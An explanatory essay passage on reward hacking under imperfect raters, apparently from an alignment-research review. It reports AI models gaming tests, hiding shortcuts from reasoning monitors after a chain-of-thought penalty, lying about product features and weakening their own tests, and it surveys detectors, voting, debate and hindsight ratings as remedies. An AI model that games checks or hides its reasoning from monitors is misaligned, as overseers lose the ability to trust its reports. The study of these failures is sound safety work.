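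Training doesn't always defeat a rater. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a detector that reads the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B. They built it before the model had learned to hack, using recordings of that activity as the model processed another language model's examples of cheating and honest problem solving. Ordinary RL later made the model hack frequently, and the unchanged detector flagged every response that the researchers' rules labelled as hacked.

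When Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the detector to guide training, hacking stayed near zero, even after twice the original number of steps. The model also passed more tests without hacking than it did with unguided training. This is a counterexample to the idea that RL will always find a fixed rater's mistakes. But they knew which exploits were possible and prepared examples of them, whereas Lindner's rater has to react to unexpected cheating.

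### Google's accidental penalty

Qwen3-4B answered without writing out any reasoning first, so the raters in these experiments saw only its answers. Many current models do write out their reasoning, and it often mentions a shortcut openly, which is very helpful to a rater. Even a rater weaker than the model can then catch hacking. In the OpenAI research described in *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o detected hacking by the stronger model o3-mini more effectively when it could read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

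*CoT Monitoring* reports that penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals helped under light training. But this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of such training in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures come from a small training run that Google analysed for this purpose, separate from any production model. In that run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%. That figure alone would overstate the penalty's success, because features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took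 without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The number of silent hacks seems to have grown even more than their share of all hacks. If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence.

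The penalty applied only to visible signs of hacking. It reduced those signs, which made the hacking itself harder to detect. This is a particular danger with rough judgement, because a rater who can't evaluate the work will rely on any admissions about it in the model's output.

### What carries over to human raters

Rewards and penalties average out the same way for any rater, so a person who detects 70% of hacks and wrongly flags 30% of honest answers has the same average effect as a program with those rates. In the coding task, a mild penalty from a person would also be too small to suppress hacking. Easier problems should help human raters too, because a model gains less from hacking when it can often succeed honestly. Google's accident could also happen with human raters if they marked a model down for admitting to shortcuts.

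The warning about early accuracy probably applies to human raters too. Wen and colleagues found that human raters became less accurate after a model had trained on signals meant to resemble human judgement. Nobody knows whether people would lose accuracy on the same outputs as the model raters did. Four language models with related training might easily share weaknesses that a programmer doesn't have, and people might miss problems that any language model would catch.

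The results for probes have no human equivalent, because a person reading an answer can't see the model's internal activity. This limitation applies to the more encouraging findings, such as Ustaomeroglu and Qu's, whose detector had information that no human rater would have.

Human raters also vary much more than the model raters in these experiments. Wong and colleagues ran their model raters with deliberate randomness turned off, so an answer that fooled a rater once would normally fool it again. People differ from each other, and the same person may judge the same answer differently at different times. Suppose that raters normally detect 90% of hacks and wrongly flag 10% of honest work, but one rater in ten always falls for a certain kind of hack. The detection rate for that kind is still 81%, which is high enough for honest work to earn more reward than hacking under the coding rewards.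 If half of the raters fall for it, the rate drops to 45% and the hack earns more. A varied group of raters is therefore safer than one fixed rater with the same average accuracy, provided that most of them don't share the same blind spot.

Tiredness is less helpful. It adds some random errors, but it also makes people skim long or difficult answers, which is a systematic error.

People can also become suspicious. The automatic raters kept the same instructions and thresholds for a whole run, even when thousands of answers redefined the test function. A programmer would probably start looking for this hack after seeing it a few times, which would raise the detection rate as the hack spread. Wong and colleagues' raters got worse at that stage. A suspicious programmer would also flag more honest answers, but the medical results suggest that training can tolerate many such mistakes.

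However, suspicion only helps if people keep rating new outputs as the model changes. One coding run produced 102,400 answers. Wen and colleagues' programmers spent about nine minutes on each program, and at that rate it would take more than 15,000 hours to rate every answer. In practice, a reward model usually does most of the scoring, and its scores won't reflect raters' growing suspicion unless somebody retrains it.

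## Ways to improve rough ratings

Developers can use imperfect raters more effectively in several ways, each of which supports at least one of the four premises behind Lindner's claim: raters see the hack, they rate it lower than honest work, the difference in ratings outweighs the hack's other rewards, and training doesn't produce better-disguised versions.

### Collecting new ratings during training

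New ratings support the last premise, because they let raters respond to the hacks that training has actually found.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks without an answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. A scoring model based on the policy supplied the reward. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for the human expert, so these results don't come from human raters.

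The researchers updated the scoring model in two ways. In one, they trained the policy until the expert's scores fell, stopped to collect the expert's written feedback on new outputs, and revised the scoring model's instructions. In the other, they fine-tuned the scoring model on new feedback at fixed intervals. They compared both with a policy that the expert scored throughout training, which took on the order of 100,000 ratings.

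| Updates to the scoring model | Share of the possible improvement, Qwen3-8B | Share of the possible improvement, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert ratings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

New instructions did not help Haiku, while fine-tuning worked well for both models. The written feedback also mattered, because when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen's scoring model on the expert's scores alone, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update.

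A rater can judge quality better than chance and still make the model worse. In some later rounds, the scoring model's ratings still correlated positively with the expert's, but training on them lowered the expert's scores. Ye and Benton also found this damage hard to reverse, which is a reason to check often.

The experiments ran each method only once or twice. The expert's opinion also defined success, so matching any mistake the expert consistently made would have counted as an improvement. New ratings can correct a reward model that no longer matches its raters' judgment, but they can't correct for problems the raters miss. Collecting them also still takes a lot of time. If an expert needs ten minutes per plan, 10,000 ratings take about 1,700 hours.

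### Combining several raters

Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three are right is

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%

In the coding task with a penalty of 3.0, the break-even accuracy was 82.5%, so this vote would be just accurate enough, while a single rater would not. Training already averages out random errors, but this leaves the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate at 0.4. The vote raises that difference to 0.67, making it more likely that the rating difference outweighs the hack's other rewards. A heavier penalty could have the same effect without extra ratings, but it would also penalize honest work more.

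Combining raters' votes helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose 20% of outputs fool every rater, and each rater independently judges 87.5% of the rest correctly. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of five is right only 79% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 80%.

Majority voting can make raters less likely to catch a hack. If 60% of raters fall for a hack, one rater chosen at random catches it 40% of the time, but a majority vote of five catches it only 32% of the time.

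*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of how much people's mistakes overlap. In the study, 475 people used online research to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. A vote of five raters whose mistakes were independent would have been right about 90% of the time, so the actual vote achieved little more than a third of that gain. The mistakes may have overlapped because some sentences were hard for everyone, but overlap weakens a vote whatever its cause.

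Practice helped more than voting. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, individual accuracy had risen to 82.7%. One practised rater was therefore slightly more accurate than a vote of about five beginners, and much cheaper.

A majority is also probably the wrong threshold for catching hacks. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of flagging the hack that 60% of raters fall for, and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging honest work. A majority of five raters flags this hack 32% of the time and honest outputs 1% of the time. That gap of 31 points is hardly better than a single rater's 30. If two objections are enough, the group flags the hack 66% of the time and honest outputs 8% of the time, a gap of 58 points. Developers who pay for five ratings should therefore not dismiss objections just because they come from a minority.

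### Discounting reward when raters disagree

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses such doubts more directly, by reducing the value of actions that raters disagree about. The program being trained chooses the action with the highest

J = μ / (1 + λ(α σ_m + β σ_h))

Here μ is the action's estimated value, σ_m is the disagreement among the program's own five estimates, and σ_h is the disagreement among raters. In most of the experiments, μ is divided by 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action with an estimated value of 4 therefore counts as 2 if σ_m and σ_h add up to 1.

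Singha added random noise to the ratings at levels from 0% to 30%. Safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4 under standard methods, but only from 0.3 to 0.4 with discounting.

These results are much less impressive than they look. The main environments are grids of at most 100 squares, where a goal is worth 10 and "trap" squares offer a tempting reward of 4. The three raters are simulated, and one is far noisier on the traps than elsewhere. Given the stated noise levels, disagreement should be nearly three times as large on the traps, so the program can locate them using a signal built into the simulation. Even so, rater disagreement alone only reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 9. The program's own uncertainty reduced them to 4, and the two together reduced them to about zero.

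The program may also have avoided the traps by achieving very little. Its average true return in the smallest grid was −4.0, exactly what a program gets if it uses all 40 moves, with a penalty of 0.1 per move, and never reaches the goal. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the program eventually converged on the goal. Singha also reports stable behaviour in two simulated walking robots, but no experiment used human raters.

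Discounting for disagreement is still sensible against hacks that fool only some raters. It fails when all raters make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to detect, and Singha acknowledges that the method preserves consistent biases. Experts would probably have disagreed about Move 37, so discounting would also discourage some excellent strategies. The formula also shrinks negative values towards zero, so disagreement about a harmful action would make it look less harmful.

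### Showing raters the consequences

Someone who rates advice before following it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. This supports the first two premises, since raters see more of what matters and are more likely to prefer honest work.

In the main task, a shopping assistant knows the features of three products and a customer has to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the assistant right after deciding what to buy. In the hindsight version, a language model simulates the result of that decision before the customer gives a rating, such as whether the new television has the 8K resolution the customer needed. Language models also play the customers and raters during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real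 benefit to customers fell, and the assistant learned to claim 8K resolution for televisions that didn't have it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the trained assistants:

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
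| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people slightly preferred the assistant that served them worse. Combining more of these ratings would not have helped, because the worse assistant had the higher average rating. After they learned the outcome, they preferred the better assistant by more than a point. This is strong evidence that people can judge results they can't predict. But these people learned the true outcome, not a simulated one, and their ratings did not train either assistant.

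Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation should help, because the simulator doesn't see the conversation and the assistant can't persuade it to make errors. They are right about persuasion, but the assistant can still exploit the simulator's systematic errors by influencing what the customer buys. If the simulator always overrates one brand, the assistant can get more reward by steering customers towards it.

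Farquhar and colleagues argue that using outcomes to fix single-step hacks, such as flattering or misleading a customer, can bring back multi-step hacks, as outcome-based approval did in their loan task. For future systems that exceed human abilities, they think it is safer to keep raters' forecasts independent of outcomes and use other methods against single-step hacks.

Hindsight, in which raters see the outcome before they judge, is most useful for advice given in a single reply and riskiest for long tasks in which the model can affect the evidence about its own success. For example, a customer can easily check a television's resolution, and the shopping assistant that recommended it can't change that resolution. But a coding agent can weaken the tests for its own program, and a rater who sees only that the program passed would reward it for doing so.

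### Help from AI critics and debaters

AI assistance can also show raters evidence that they would have missed. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised this to 73.3%.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Showing two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts didn't help either. In the later round with practised raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, made raters less accurate.

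A critic that tells raters what to conclude can therefore replace their mistakes with its own. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but their comments were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often.

Sharing one critique may also make raters' errors less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a tiny trial in which four people who worked from the same AI critique gave a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four similar ratings provide little more information than one if they all follow the same critique. Sharing only evidence may be less of a problem. When Jain and colleagues showed raters only search results and quotations, a vote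 raised accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%.

Debate did help people in a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which included five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, with three short turns each. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

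Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but the increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

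Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so these people were still very rough raters even after a debate. The study shows that debate can correct some false beliefs, which are a source of systematic error. Debate added nothing for Jain and colleagues' raters, possibly because they could look things up online.

Results with model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training with debate reduced reward hacking, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit a model judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew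 stronger.

AI can also save expert time by rating the easy cases. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of sentences. When people instead rated the 280 sentences (15%) where its confidence was lowest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, or 91.3% if they saw the AI's evidence. During training, however, a policy could learn to write false sentences that the AI accepts with high confidence, and no person would see them. Sending people a random sample of the high-confidence cases would reduce this risk with little extra work.

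### Working out what raters believed

A developer who knows what a rater believed can sometimes infer what the rater values from a mistaken rating. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If the developer knows that the rater believed the hand had grasped it, they can infer from the high rating that the rater values grasping, and reward real grasping in training.

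Their theory describes each output by a list of features. If R_i is the value of feature i to the rater, then

rating = Σ (believed amount of feature i) · R_i

true value = Σ (actual amount of feature i) · R_i

The developer uses the ratings and the beliefs to solve for the values R_i, then applies those values to what the model actually did.

For example, suppose a working program is worth 1 and a security hole subtracts 3. A rater sees two working programs, each with a security hole, but notices only one hole, so the ratings are 1 and −2. A reward model that doesn't account for the rater's beliefs averages these to −0.5, which implies a penalty of only 1.5 per hole instead of 3. A developer who knows which hole the rater noticed can recover the full penalty and apply it to both programs.

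This suits rough judgement well, because the rater doesn't have to catch every security hole. But they have to catch some, unless the developer has other information about what the rater values. If the rater never notices a hole, their ratings will be the same whether they hate security holes or like them, as Lang and Forré show in a similar example.

The hard part is finding out what raters believe, which Mindermann and Armstrong's argument implies can't be done from ratings alone. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal activity to represent what happened, and the internal activity of a version adapted to think like a human rater to represent what the rater noticed. They call the proposal preliminary, and it isn't clear that telling a model to think like a person would change its internal activity in the right way.

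A simpler version could work when raters only lack information. Developers would train the reward model on exactly what the raters saw, such as an installation log, and then use it to score the full record, including any hidden error. The reward model might then give a hidden failure a low score because raters disliked similar failures that they could see. Developers could also ask raters what they think the model did. Ye and Benton found that written feedback was more robust than scores, which suggests that this would help, although their expert was a language model.

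### Where to spend expert time

| Remedy | Errors it mainly reduces | Expert time | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ratings during training | Systematic errors in the reward model | High, but much less than rating every output | None |
| Majority vote of five | Random | Five times as much per output | Modest gain |
| Discounting disagreement | Systematic errors that only some raters make | Several ratings per output | None |
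| Simulated consequences | Systematic errors caused by persuasion | A little more per output | Large gain, but with true outcomes |
| AI evidence or debate | Systematic errors caused by missing knowledge or false beliefs | More reading, but less overall if AI rates the easy cases | Mixed |
| Modelling beliefs | Systematic errors that raters sometimes avoid | Extra time to record beliefs | None |

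Majority voting is the easiest of these methods to adopt, but it is often a poor use of experts. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 ratings. They could buy five votes on each of 2,000 outputs at the start of training, or rate 2,000 new outputs once each at five points during training. The second plan gives a noisier rating of each output, but it gives raters five chances to notice a new hack. It is probably better, especially if the raters differ from one another and write down why they objected.
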